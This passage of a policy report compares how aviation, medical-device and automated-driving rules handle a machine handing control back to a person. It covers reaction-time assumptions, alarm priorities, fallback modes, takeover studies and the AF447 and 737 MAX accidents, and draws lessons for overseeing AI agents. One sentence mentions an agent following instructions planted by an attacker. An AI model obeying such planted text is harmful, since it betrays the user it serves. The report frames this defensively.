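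EASA specifies that when a pilot deliberately disconnects the autopilot, the warning should sound for at least one full cycle. Otherwise, the same press that switched off the autopilot might silence the warning before the other pilot heard it. After an unexpected disconnect, the tone should repeat until the crew cancels it, according to the FAA's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013), a digest of cockpit alerting rules.

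The circular makes the same distinction for autothrust. If it disconnects automatically, the visual indication should remain until the crew cancels it. If a pilot disconnects it, the indication may disappear after a minimum period, as long as there was also a sound. A crew that did not choose the handoff therefore has to acknowledge it. The acknowledgement is evidence that somebody noticed, though a pilot can silence the tone without understanding why the autopilot disconnected.

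### Assumed reaction times

The rule prohibits the flight guidance system from causing hazardous deviations in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The circular converts this phrase into seconds for certification tests.

Testers simulate a fault at the most critical combination of conditions such as weight, altitude and speed. They then allow time for recognition, which ends when a pilot with no outside view could be expected to realise that action is needed. This recognition time should normally be at least one second for a sudden fault, and a manufacturer that claims less must justify it. The test pilot may begin to recover only after a separate reaction time has also passed.

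| Phase of flight | Reaction time after recognition | Shortest usual total for a sudden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 2 s |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None | 1 s |

Pilots are assumed to react faster on approach because they should be monitoring the aircraft closely. No delay is assumed when they are already steering by hand through the autopilot.

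These times limit how far a faulty autopilot may move the aircraft before anyone intervenes. In manoeuvring tests, for example, the bank angle should not exceed 60 degrees. Suppose a fault occurs in a 30-degree turn and steepens the bank at a constant rate. With a two-second total, the fault could roll the aircraft at up to 15 degrees per second, ignoring the time needed to stop the roll. If the FAA assumed four seconds, the limit would fall to 7.5 degrees per second. A manufacturer might meet this tighter limit by restricting how hard the autopilot can move the controls or by detecting faults sooner.

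Another option is to restrict where pilots may use the autopilot. Testers measure how much height the aircraft loses between an autopilot fault and the recovery. For an approach without vertical guidance, an autopilot that lacks protection against failures typically has a minimum height of 50 feet above the runway or twice the measured loss, whichever is greater. If the aircraft lost 80 feet in the test, pilots would have to disconnect the autopilot by 160 feet.

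The weak point in this method is judging when the pilot will recognise a fault. If the fault develops slowly, the reaction time does not start until there is something to notice. In cruise, testers can assume that an altitude alert will reveal a climb or descent, but according to the circular, a slow roll may go unrecognised for a significant time unless the aircraft has a bank angle alert. The Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents also gave reason to doubt that surprised crews always respond as testers assume.

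A similar test could work for AI agents. A regulator could assume how long a user needs to notice that an agent is misspending money, probably hours rather than seconds, and limit what the agent can spend in that time.

### "Bark before bite"

An autopilot can hide a problem by compensating for it. As ice builds up on the wings, for example, the autopilot may keep adjusting the controls until it reaches the limit of its authority and disconnects. The crew suddenly has to fly an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and handling badly.

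The circular therefore recommends an alert before the handoff in such cases, a principle known as "bark before bite". Possible triggers include a sustained sideways or pitch command and a bank angle beyond the autopilot's normal limits. The crew responds by gripping the controls firmly, disconnecting the autopilot and retrimming the aircraft. In its 2004 proposal, the FAA gave manufacturers a reason to install such an alert. Those that did could omit the recognition and reaction delays when testing the jolt at disengagement, because the pilot would be expecting it.

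When the aircraft is out of trim, the FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged. If the manufacturer has designed it to disconnect in that condition, the crew should be alerted early enough to recognise the problem and disconnect it manually before it disconnects automatically. The circular does not specify how many seconds this should be.

Some commenters on the earlier policy statement objected that keeping an autopilot engaged after a failure would prolong and worsen the failure's effects. They also expected frequent nuisance alerts. The FAA agreed that the policy needed clarifying. If a failure requires an immediate disconnect and the system cannot detect it in advance, the autopilot must still disconnect immediately, without a preceding alert.

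Advance notice of a disconnect makes sense when a working autopilot is running out of control authority, but it can be dangerous when the autopilot is faulty. The same is probably true of AI agents. An agent approaching its spending limit can reasonably keep working while it alerts its user, but one following instructions planted by an attacker should stop first.

### What the autopilot is doing now, and next

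A pilot can take over from an autopilot more easily if its behaviour was clear beforehand. Autopilots have many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate. A pilot can arm a mode to take effect when a condition is met, and the system can revert to a different mode by itself. The rule requires a display of the current mode, any armed modes and any change of mode. The position of a selector switch is not enough, because it shows what the pilot selected, which may differ from what the system is doing.

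The FAA circular recommends showing active and armed modes in different locations and colours. When an armed mode becomes active, the display should draw attention to the change, for example by flashing or boxing the text for ten seconds. Manufacturers should use sounds only in special cases. But the FAA notes that crews in service have missed mode changes on the display, especially when busy, so manufacturers should consider the consequences of a missed change and add an alert if necessary.

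The display should also show when instructions conflict. If a pilot tells the autopilot to climb and then selects an altitude below the aircraft, the crew should be able to see what the system will do by default. Much the same problem arises when a user gives an AI agent two incompatible instructions.

### Three levels of alert

When an autopilot disconnects, the crew also has every other cockpit system to attend to. Section 25.1322 of the US regulations and its EASA counterpart therefore rank alerts by how quickly the crew must notice and respond.

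| Level | What the crew must do | Colour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red | The autopilot disconnects |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow | The autothrust disconnects |
| Advisory | Be aware, and perhaps respond afterwards | Any except red or green | One of several autopilots drops out and the crew only needs to know |

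The autothrust gets only a caution because the crew does not normally have to change the engine power at once.

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two of sight, sound and touch, much as a car's transition demand must. Advisories normally need to use only one, and the FAA recommends against a general alert sound for them.

Pilots must be able to acknowledge and silence each attention-getting signal unless it has to be continuous. A stall warning's distinctive tone, for example, should normally continue until the danger has passed. After a pilot silences an alert, it should normally re-arm automatically so that it can sound again.

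The crew must also be able to suppress an alert if a fault in the alerting system caused it and it interferes with flying the aircraft. They must not be able to do this by accident or by "habitual reflexive action", and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is suppressed.

When several alerts occur together, the most urgent comes first. EASA's guidance recommends playing one sound at a time and normally letting it finish, but a more urgent alert must interrupt if waiting would delay the crew's response. The interrupted alert may repeat if the problem persists. Manufacturers should inhibit alerts that would dangerously distract the crew in a particular phase of flight. The FAA's digest suggests fewer than ten distinctive tones, based on studies of how many a crew can readily tell apart.

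Many alerts direct the crew to a checklist. EASA gives the autopilot disconnect alert as an example of one that may not, because training or basic airmanship covers the correct response.

### A crew already at the controls

Section 25.1329 does not require a minimum period before an autopilot disconnects, a check that a pilot is ready to take over, or a default action if neither pilot responds. A car without these safeguards could not get approval under Regulation 157.

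The aviation rule can omit them because it assumes a trained crew is already supervising the flight. The FAA traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce the crew's workload without relieving it of responsibility for the flight path. Its 1968 guidance called for at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times. On this view, a pilot only has to resume flying by hand when the autopilot disconnects, whereas the driver of an automated car may legitimately have been watching a film.

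The rule relies on a qualified pilot being in the seat, paying attention and able to act within seconds, but not necessarily with hands on the controls. If the autopilot gives no advance alert, manufacturers testing the jolt at disengagement should assume that the pilot's hands are off.

In its policy statement, the FAA accepted that attention alone is not enough, concluding from recent accidents that crews could not reliably detect an autopilot's misbehaviour from the feel and sound of the aircraft. One commenter feared that extra alerts would make pilots more dependent on automation and less likely to monitor it. The FAA answered that alerts were an added safeguard for a vigilant crew, and compared them with the ground-proximity warnings already in use. That argument still depends on a vigilant crew. Airlines can train and roster their pilots, but the developer of a consumer agent cannot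 do this with its users.

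## How must a medical device call for human help?

Most medical alarms call a person to act on a patient, and only some devices hand over work the way a car or an autopilot does. A patient monitor doesn't treat the patient, so its alarm calls a nurse to do something no machine was doing. A ventilator or an automated insulin system does perform a task, and if it stops, somebody has to take over or the patient goes without. AI agents do both, since an agent may report a problem it has noticed or stop partway through a job.

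The main international standard on medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, applies in either case. It classifies alarms by cause (IEC, 2006). A physiological alarm comes from a measurement of the patient, such as low blood oxygen. A technical alarm comes from the equipment, for example when a tube is blocked or a sensor has come loose. On a device that delivers treatment, a technical alarm often signals that a handoff has begun.

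### What the alarm standard leaves open

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published the alarm standard in 2006 and amended it in 2012 and 2020. The combined text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), mainly regulates how a device calls for help. It does not specify which devices need alarms, what should set one off or how urgent a given alarm is. The manufacturer decides these matters through its own risk analysis, unless a separate standard for that type of device specifies them. But if a manufacturer relies on notifying a person as a way to control a risk, it must fit an alarm system that complies with the standard.

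The IEC plans to merge the alarm standard and the standard for devices that adjust treatment themselves into a fourth edition of its general standard for medical electrical equipment. According to In Compliance Magazine's *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards and the 4th Edition*, the first nearly complete draft for voting is due in late 2028, under a schedule from a November 2025 meeting. Manufacturers will probably work to the 2020 text for several more years.

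### How severity and speed set the priority

The manufacturer assigns each alarm a high, medium or low priority based on how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody responded and how soon the injury would begin.

| Worst likely result if nobody responds | Injury could begin before a person can usually act | A person usually has time to act | Injury would begin later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | High | High | Medium |
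| Injury that heals | High | Medium | Low |
| Discomfort or minor injury that heals | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2012) calls the three speeds at which harm can develop "immediate", "prompt" and "delayed", and defines them without numbers. The standard's explanatory notes, which a consultancy reproduces in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, give rough ranges. An immediate problem, such as ventricular fibrillation or the failure of a heart-lung bypass machine, is likely to injure or kill within seconds to several minutes. High or low blood pressure is normally a prompt problem, which takes at least several minutes to cause injury. Failure of a maintenance-fluid pump is a delayed problem, which takes many minutes or hours to do so. If the pump failure could at worst cause an injury that heals, its alarm would have low priority.

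The "immediate" column covers harm that usually develops too fast for a person to prevent, so an alarm alone may be useless. The IEC therefore adds that equipment which delivers treatment should, where practicable, have automatic mechanisms to stop it from causing immediate death or permanent injury. A radiation machine whose beam is stuck on needs to shut itself off without waiting for a person. Regulation 157 similarly requires the car to brake for a sudden obstacle instead of asking the driver to. An AI agent that could empty a bank account in two seconds would also need a built-in block, since an urgent message to its owner would arrive too late.

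Manufacturers should give each alarm the lowest priority that their risk analysis allows. According to Har-El, many types of equipment need no high-priority alarms. Under the standard, it is an error to set the priority either too high or too low. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020) introduced a test for this. An alarm is "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that, to prevent harm, somebody had to act within the time its priority implies. A high-priority alarm that could safely have waited an hour fails the test. A regulator could judge an agent's approval requests similarly, by asking a panel how many in a sample needed an answer and how soon.

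### Lights, sounds and the expected response

The standard gives each priority its own signal. The light and sound patterns below come from the 2006 edition, and the expected responses come from the explanatory notes to the 2012 amendment.

| Priority | Light | Sound pulses in each burst | Gap between bursts | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Red, flashing 1.4 to 2.8 times a second | 10 | 2.5 to 15 s | Stop other work and attend at once |
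| Medium | Yellow, flashing 0.4 to 0.8 times a second | 3 | 2.5 to 30 s | Finish a brief task first, or find a colleague |
| Low | Cyan or yellow, steady | 1 or 2, or no sound | More than 15 s, or no repeat | Deal with it at a convenient time |

The priority levels resemble those for cockpit alerts, but a nurse is usually busy with something unrelated when an alarm sounds. The IEC gives the example of a carer performing a sterile procedure on another patient, who would have to stop for a high-priority alarm even if it later proved false. A medium-priority alarm allows a minute or a few minutes to respond. A low-priority alarm should not interrupt anybody, but if nobody deals with it in reasonable time, the device should raise it to medium or high priority.

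Every alarm needs a visual signal. If other devices may be nearby, staff must be able to tell from four metres away which one needs attention and how urgently. The specific problem and its priority must be legible from one metre. This lets a nurse decide from the doorway whether to hurry, and learn the details at the bedside. Sound is required only if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows a need for it, although the IEC recommends it for medium- and high-priority alarms on devices that staff do not watch continuously.

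Hospitals are full of beeping equipment, and nurses can't tell from pulse patterns what kind of problem has occurred. Since 2020, manufacturers have had two alternatives. One is a set of sounds from the standard, which combines a tone for the priority with a sound that resembles something in the real world and suggests the type of problem. The other is a different technology, such as synthetic speech, if they have tested it with users. The IEC recommends that any device with several sets of sounds include the standard's own set.

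Noise can drown out any of these alarms. If staff can turn down the volume on a device with high-priority alarms, the hospital must be able to set a minimum volume, or the device must show when its alarm may be inaudible. The manufacturer may also make the volume rise while an alarm remains unresolved.

### Delay: a duty to disclose

A device takes time to detect a problem and then to sound the alarm. A heart monitor might wait for several abnormal beats so that a single one does not set off the alarm. The 2006 edition does not cap this delay. If the longest detection time and the longest signalling time add up to more than ten seconds, the manufacturer must publish statistics on the delay in the instructions for use. It must also disclose the delay if the average detection time and the average signalling time add up to more than five seconds.

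A monitor that took 40 seconds to sound could therefore meet this clause if its manual explained the delay, although the manufacturer would still have to justify the delay in the risk analysis. Regulation 157, by contrast, requires a car to escalate its warnings within four seconds. Disclosure suits a standard that covers thousands of types of device, but it helps only if someone at the hospital reads the manual and plans staffing around the delay.

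### Pausing, switching off and acknowledging

Staff must be able to silence an alarm while they treat the patient. The standard lists five ways to do this, which differ mainly in what stops and when it starts again.

| State | What stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Audio paused | Sound | After a set time |
| Audio off | Sound | When a person ends it |
| Alarm paused | All alarm signals | After a set time |
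| Alarm off | All alarm signals | When a person ends it |
| Acknowledged | Sound, for current alarms only | When the problem ends, or after a set time |

A nurse who acknowledges an alarm accepts that a known problem exists but still wants to hear about new ones. The IEC describes a patient on home oxygen who walks to another room. The patient's blood oxygen drops, as expected, and should recover within a few minutes. A carer can acknowledge that alarm without silencing the whole monitor, which will still sound if something else goes wrong.

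Several rules limit how alarms can be silenced. The device must show a symbol when someone has silenced it, and if only the sound is off, the text identifying the problem must stay on the display. Only the hospital, or other organisation responsible for the device, can set the maximum length of an adjustable pause. A control that switches off all alarms indefinitely is acceptable only if the risk assessment supports it for the place where the device is used. The hospital must be able to disable that control. The device must also have a periodic reminder that its alarms are off, although under the 2006 text the hospital can disable the reminder too.

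Under the 2020 amendment, while alarms are paused or off, the device may stop processing the measurements behind them. The IEC notes that the device then cannot log the events it would have detected, so an investigator could find an empty log for the period in which the patient deteriorated. A rule for AI agents should separate alerts from logging, so that a user who mutes approval requests does not also stop the record of what the agent did.

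### What the log contains

The standard does not require an alarm log. In this respect it is weaker than Regulation 157, under which a car cannot keep driving itself without a working recorder. For medical devices that have a log, the IEC distinguishes between one that staff use during treatment and one that the hospital examines afterwards.

The log for staff must record every high- and medium-priority alarm and when it occurred. The 2012 version required this only for high-priority alarms. The log should also record when somebody silenced an alarm and, on systems that accept a reply, whether that person took responsibility for it. The hospital's log must contain all of this, plus the alarm settings and every change to them. This log must survive a shutdown, and it must be impossible for staff or the hospital to edit or delete its entries.

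The settings matter because many failures to call for help begin with how a threshold was set. If a nurse widened the limits on a monitor at midnight and the patient's heart rate later fell without an alarm, someone reading only the alarm log would suspect a faulty monitor. An agent that didn't ask for approval before a large purchase would look faulty in the same way if the log omitted that its user had raised its spending limit the week before.

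### When the carer is somewhere else

Alarms often have to travel from the bedside to a central desk or a nurse's handset. The 2020 amendment classifies the systems that carry these alarms by whether staff may rely on them.

In a distributed alarm system, each element must confirm that it has delivered the alarm to the next, or the system must raise a technical alarm. Suppose a monitor sends an alarm through a hospital server to a handset, and the wireless link to the handset fails. The failure must not impair anything except the remote function, so the monitor still sounds at the bedside. The system must also raise a technical alarm on all the relevant devices that notify staff. The IEC adds that manufacturers should make equipment revert to a safe mode, such as a louder local alarm or a backup connection.

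If a nurse has switched off all sound at the bedside because the handset will ring instead, and the link to the handset then fails, the bedside device must automatically turn its sound back on. The nurse can switch it off again, but only after the device has had a chance to signal the failure.

A distributed information system sends details about alarms without guaranteeing delivery. A doctor may find one useful for checking a patient's readings from home, but another system has to alert the staff. A remote receiver that cannot meet the stricter rules must carry a warning against relying on it to receive alarms. The IEC's example is a one-way pager, which cannot report that a message failed to arrive.

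Confirmed delivery establishes only that the message reached a device. A more demanding type of system also accepts a reply, and the IEC defines three outcomes:

- The carer accepts responsibility for dealing with the alarm. The system may then silence it.
- The carer rejects responsibility, perhaps because of another emergency. The system can use this to escalate the alarm or redirect it to a colleague.
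- The carer does neither within a specified period. The system then automatically records responsibility as "undefined", which indicates that the person is not responding.

The system must treat a broken connection as a technical fault, not as "undefined", because a louder message will not help if the network is down. A carer can also withdraw an acceptance while the problem continues, which is useful if a second patient collapses while the carer is on the way to the first.

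This part of the medical rules transfers most directly to AI agents. Consumer agents reach their users mainly through phones, and a notification that nobody can confirm would count only as information under the IEC's scheme. Treating silence as consent would be an even worse mistake, since the user may be asleep, the phone may be off or the message may never have arrived. An agent law could require developers to record delivery and response separately, and to prevent the agent from taking a risky action until they have recorded both.

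### Devices that adjust treatment themselves

Some devices monitor a patient and adjust the treatment in response, without waiting for a clinician. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the device measures the effect of each adjustment and uses it to choose the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists examples in its guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), including ventilators that adjust oxygen, anaesthesia machines that adjust the dose of anaesthetic and systems that control insulin delivery.

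The guidance is not binding. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to determine which recommendations apply to their device and to justify the choice when they seek permission to sell it. The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. A note on the document refers manufacturers to the FDA's revised quality management rules, which took effect in February 2026. For definitions and further examples, the guidance refers to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for developing closed-loop controllers.

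The FDA guidance lists some hazards that automation can create, such as flawed algorithms, operation that users cannot follow, and automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine's information without checking it. It also defines complacency, which occurs when people monitor a device less closely because they trust it. Automation bias and complacency make a handoff harder because the person may have stopped following the treatment long before the device needs help.

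When the device detects a fault and closed-loop control stops, it enters a fallback mode, according to the consultancy RegDesk's summary of the guidance's definitions. The manufacturer has to decide what treatment, if any, continues in that mode. Returning the task to a clinician may not work. The FDA says one benefit of closed-loop control is that it can deliver treatment when time constraints make manual control unsuitable, and if people were too slow to make the adjustments before the fault, they will still be too slow after it.

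### Fallback in automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and software that adjusts the background dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can cause confusion or unconsciousness, and too little for several hours can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Stopping the pump is therefore not safe for long. Continuing at the last rate is also unsafe, because the software may have raised it to correct a temporary peak in glucose.

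Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which the FDA approved in 2016, responds in stages when its glucose sensor stops sending readings. The pump first switches to a fixed rate based on the user's recent insulin needs, which it can maintain for up to 90 minutes. Automatic control resumes if the readings return. Otherwise, the pump leaves automatic mode, alerts the user and delivers the background rate the user programmed in advance. The user can then check the sensor or measure glucose from a drop of blood, and insulin continues to flow in the meantime.

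Insulet's Omnipod 5 doses more cautiously. After 20 minutes without readings, it gives the lower of the user's programmed rate and a rate based on recent automatic delivery. The display shows that automation is limited, and an alert follows if readings are missing for about an hour.

Both products start a default action before the handoff is complete, and that action is a reduced version of the same task. The user has already prepared part of it by programming the background rate. This is a better model for many AI agents than the car's default of stopping. For example, an agent that manages a shop's stock could keep placing routine orders at last month's quantities while it waits for its owner, but order nothing else.

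US law already requires some of this planning. For insulin pumps that take commands from separate controllers, 21 CFR 880.5730 requires measures to keep treatment safe when the pump loses contact with the controller and when the connection returns. A pump that received a queue of outdated commands on reconnecting could deliver a dangerous dose. Similarly, an AI agent that regained access to a user's accounts could carry out instructions that no longer made sense.

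The main limitation of fallback is that the device must first detect the fault. A missing reading is obvious, but if a sensor reports a plausible but falsely high glucose value, the software may deliver more insulin while appearing to work normally. The same problem arises when an autopilot rolls an aircraft too slowly for anyone to feel.

### No deadline for the person

Neither the IEC standards nor the FDA guidance sets a response time for the human. Their time limits and disclosure duties apply to the device or its manufacturer. For example, the alarm standard specifies the gaps between bursts of sound and requires a device to restore its alarm settings after a power cut of up to 30 seconds. In IEC 60601-1-10, "response time" refers to the controller. The alarm standard's definition does not even set the length of the period after which responsibility becomes "undefined".

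According to Har-El, an alarm's priority suggests how quickly to respond, but the carer decides based on their own assessment. This is reasonable in a hospital, where a nurse may have two urgent alarms at once and would have to choose between them even if each had a fixed deadline.

But the manufacturer still has to assume how quickly people will respond when it sets an alarm's priority. To choose between "immediate" and "prompt", it has to judge whether a person would usually have time to act. Suppose a fault would cause a reversible injury after four minutes. A manufacturer that expects a nurse within two minutes would give the alarm medium priority, while one that expects a nurse within six would give it high priority. The two-minute estimate may be right for an intensive care unit but badly wrong for a ward at night or a patient's home. The FAA at least publishes the reaction times it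 assumes for pilots, so others can test them against how pilots behave.

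## Do people take over in the time the rules assume?

Most drivers in experiments touch the wheel or brake within a few seconds of a takeover request, well within the ten seconds an automated car must normally wait. But some take far longer, and a driver who has touched the controls may not yet know what is happening on the road. Training does not remove the problem. The pilots of Air France flight 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed even though they had their hands on the controls.

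### Touching, understanding and performing

"Takeover time" can mean the time a person needs to touch the controls, to understand the situation, or to perform as well as someone who had been in charge all along. Most experiments report the time to touch the controls, because a simulator can record it directly from the pedals and steering wheel.

Understanding the situation takes longer. Researchers call this understanding situational awareness and divide it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver might see traffic cones after two seconds but need several more to realise that the lane ends and that the van alongside will have to move over. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds from studies of this process.

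The same report describes an experiment with 97 drivers in simulators at two universities. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while the participants watched a film on a phone, played Tetris, read a magazine, solved a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. A beep and a visual alert then signalled them to take over, for roadworks at 68 mph or because a 37 mph traffic jam had cleared. The researchers told them to take control when they felt "ready and safe", and did not mention ten seconds.

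Many participants took over quickly, but some needed more than ten seconds. Even putting the lid back on a pen could delay them. Participants using phones often carried on with the film or game after they had started to drive. They took over fast partly because they had not stopped what they were doing, so they would have scored well on a test that measured only speed.

Eye-tracking showed that participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request. They looked mainly at the road and the speedometer, which would probably satisfy the attentiveness test in Regulation 157.

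Taking longer than ten seconds would not in itself cause a crash, because the car has to keep driving or stop itself. But the driver might then take over a car that was already braking on a motorway.

How well people drive after a takeover is harder to measure, because researchers need to know how the same person would have driven without the automation. The Department for Transport lists a lack of baseline information as one of the study's limitations. Its researchers found no significant effect of any particular activity on how well participants kept to their lane, but results varied widely between people.

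### The 2019 meta-analysis

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request, or a hazard on the road, and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies supplied 520 average times, each for one group in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

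The time drivers take to respond depends heavily on the time they have, so ten seconds may not be more than three times what they need. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers who had three seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had seven took 3.04. The longest average in the meta-analysis came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A slow response can be a careful one, because drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

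Most of the results, 295 of 520, came from urgent situations, in which the driver had eight seconds or less before a collision or had been told to react as fast as possible. Drivers took over in an average of 2.25 seconds in these situations, compared with 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones.

Of two smaller reviews that estimated how much time is enough, one concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other that ten seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe figure from their own data, because averages are a poor guide to the rare cases that end in a crash. The averages also leave out people who never responded, so they make drivers look faster than they are.

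### The slowest drivers

Suppose nine drivers take over in three seconds and a tenth takes 23. The average is five seconds, so a ten-second allowance looks generous, but it is too short for one driver in ten.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied routine takeovers, such as planned motorway exits, instead of emergencies. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton criticised designing handoffs around mean or median takeover times.

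At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. If an automated car under Regulation 157 started its minimum risk manoeuvre after ten seconds and braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would stop after about 18 seconds. The slowest driver would have reached for the controls almost eight seconds after the car stopped. That driver was under no pressure and might have been faster in an emergency, but one of the main situations the regulation covers, a planned exit, is not an emergency either.

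*‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton's announcement of the results, advised designers to consider the range of times as well as the average. A rule could do this by requiring that a stated share of users, say 99%, can respond in the time allowed, and by setting a default action for the rest. The default action matters more than the exact percentage because no allowance is long enough for a driver who has fallen asleep.

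Testing such a rule would take many participants. Under the Department for Transport's design, 97 participants each did eight trials, for 776 takeovers in all. If one takeover in a thousand went badly wrong, an experiment of that size would have roughly a 46% chance of including no such case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accidents may come from even rarer events, such as the slowest one in 100,000 response times (those beyond the 99.999th percentile). No laboratory could run enough trials to find those reliably.

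### Drivers on real roads

Recordings from cars in ordinary use can capture far more takeovers. Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 of them from 364 drivers for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, and left out takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

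In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 78.5% of the cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before, so the danger peaked when the person was already in control. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

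This shows that a safety assessment should also cover the moments after the transfer. It does not prove that the drivers did worse than the system would have, because people tend to take over when a situation is deteriorating, and it may keep deteriorating briefly whoever is driving.

The study also cannot show whether ten seconds is enough. These cars had assisted driving, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without any request. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off. A driver absorbed in a film would have been much less ready to take over.

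Researchers have tested takeover requests on real roads and test tracks, but Wang and Zhou describe those studies as small and scripted. For example, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a car in which a person imitated the automation, and asked them to think aloud. The assessors stressed the need to check the surroundings immediately and to understand why the request had come. Eight experts cannot establish how the public would respond, but the steps they stressed are the ones that participants in the British simulators tended to miss.

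### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left for a rest break, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the official causes, the first of which is that ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

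The final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, makes it possible to time what followed.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 11 s | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds |
| 97 s | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

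The pilot flying took the controls almost at once, so the handoff would have passed a test of reaction time. But the pilot also pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The crew had to lower the nose to recover, but the pilot flying mostly held it up, and all 228 people on board died.

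Within about ten seconds, the co-pilots knew that something was wrong with the airspeed readings, but not what had caused it or which procedure applied. The aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent speeds, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, and not the fault itself. About a minute after the disconnection, the three airspeed displays agreed again for a time, but by then the pilots no longer had a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing.

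The BEA says designers expected crews to react to a stall warning within a few seconds. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the warning. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to identify the stall warning among the noise. Other crews had dismissed stall warnings as false in earlier incidents, so the BEA did not treat the lack of reaction as unique to these pilots.

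The warning was also misleading. It cut out when the measured airspeed fell too low, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, the pilot then pulled the nose back up.

The captain returned to find the aircraft descending rapidly, warnings sounding intermittently, and two colleagues who said they had lost control. To diagnose the problem, the captain needed to ask them what had happened, but the BEA concluded that urgency and stress prevented this. A user who opens an AI agent's alert in the middle of a failure could face the same difficulty, and would have no colleague to ask.

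### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were flying by hand when an automatic function called MCAS, acting on a false reading from one sensor, moved the tail to push the nose down. They had to recognise what the automation was doing and stop it, rather than take over from an autopilot that had disconnected.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines how Boeing expected pilots to take over. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to counter it and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. The assumptions also affected the design, because Boeing relied on a timely response when it rated the hazard "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

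Boeing had checked pilots' response in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could set off MCAS. Its test pilots therefore did not face the failure's other effects, which included a violently shaking control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Three crews later met the real failure, and each responded differently:

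- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim, which moves the tail. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew finished the flight by trimming manually.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
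- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the fault quickly and follow a long-standing procedure, according to Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board*, an Associated Press report. The first Lion Air crew partly supports this view, since they found the right procedure and landed, but they did so only after several movements of the tail, which is not what "immediate" suggests. The NTSB's chairman said that investigators had found a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced, and that the recommendation report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

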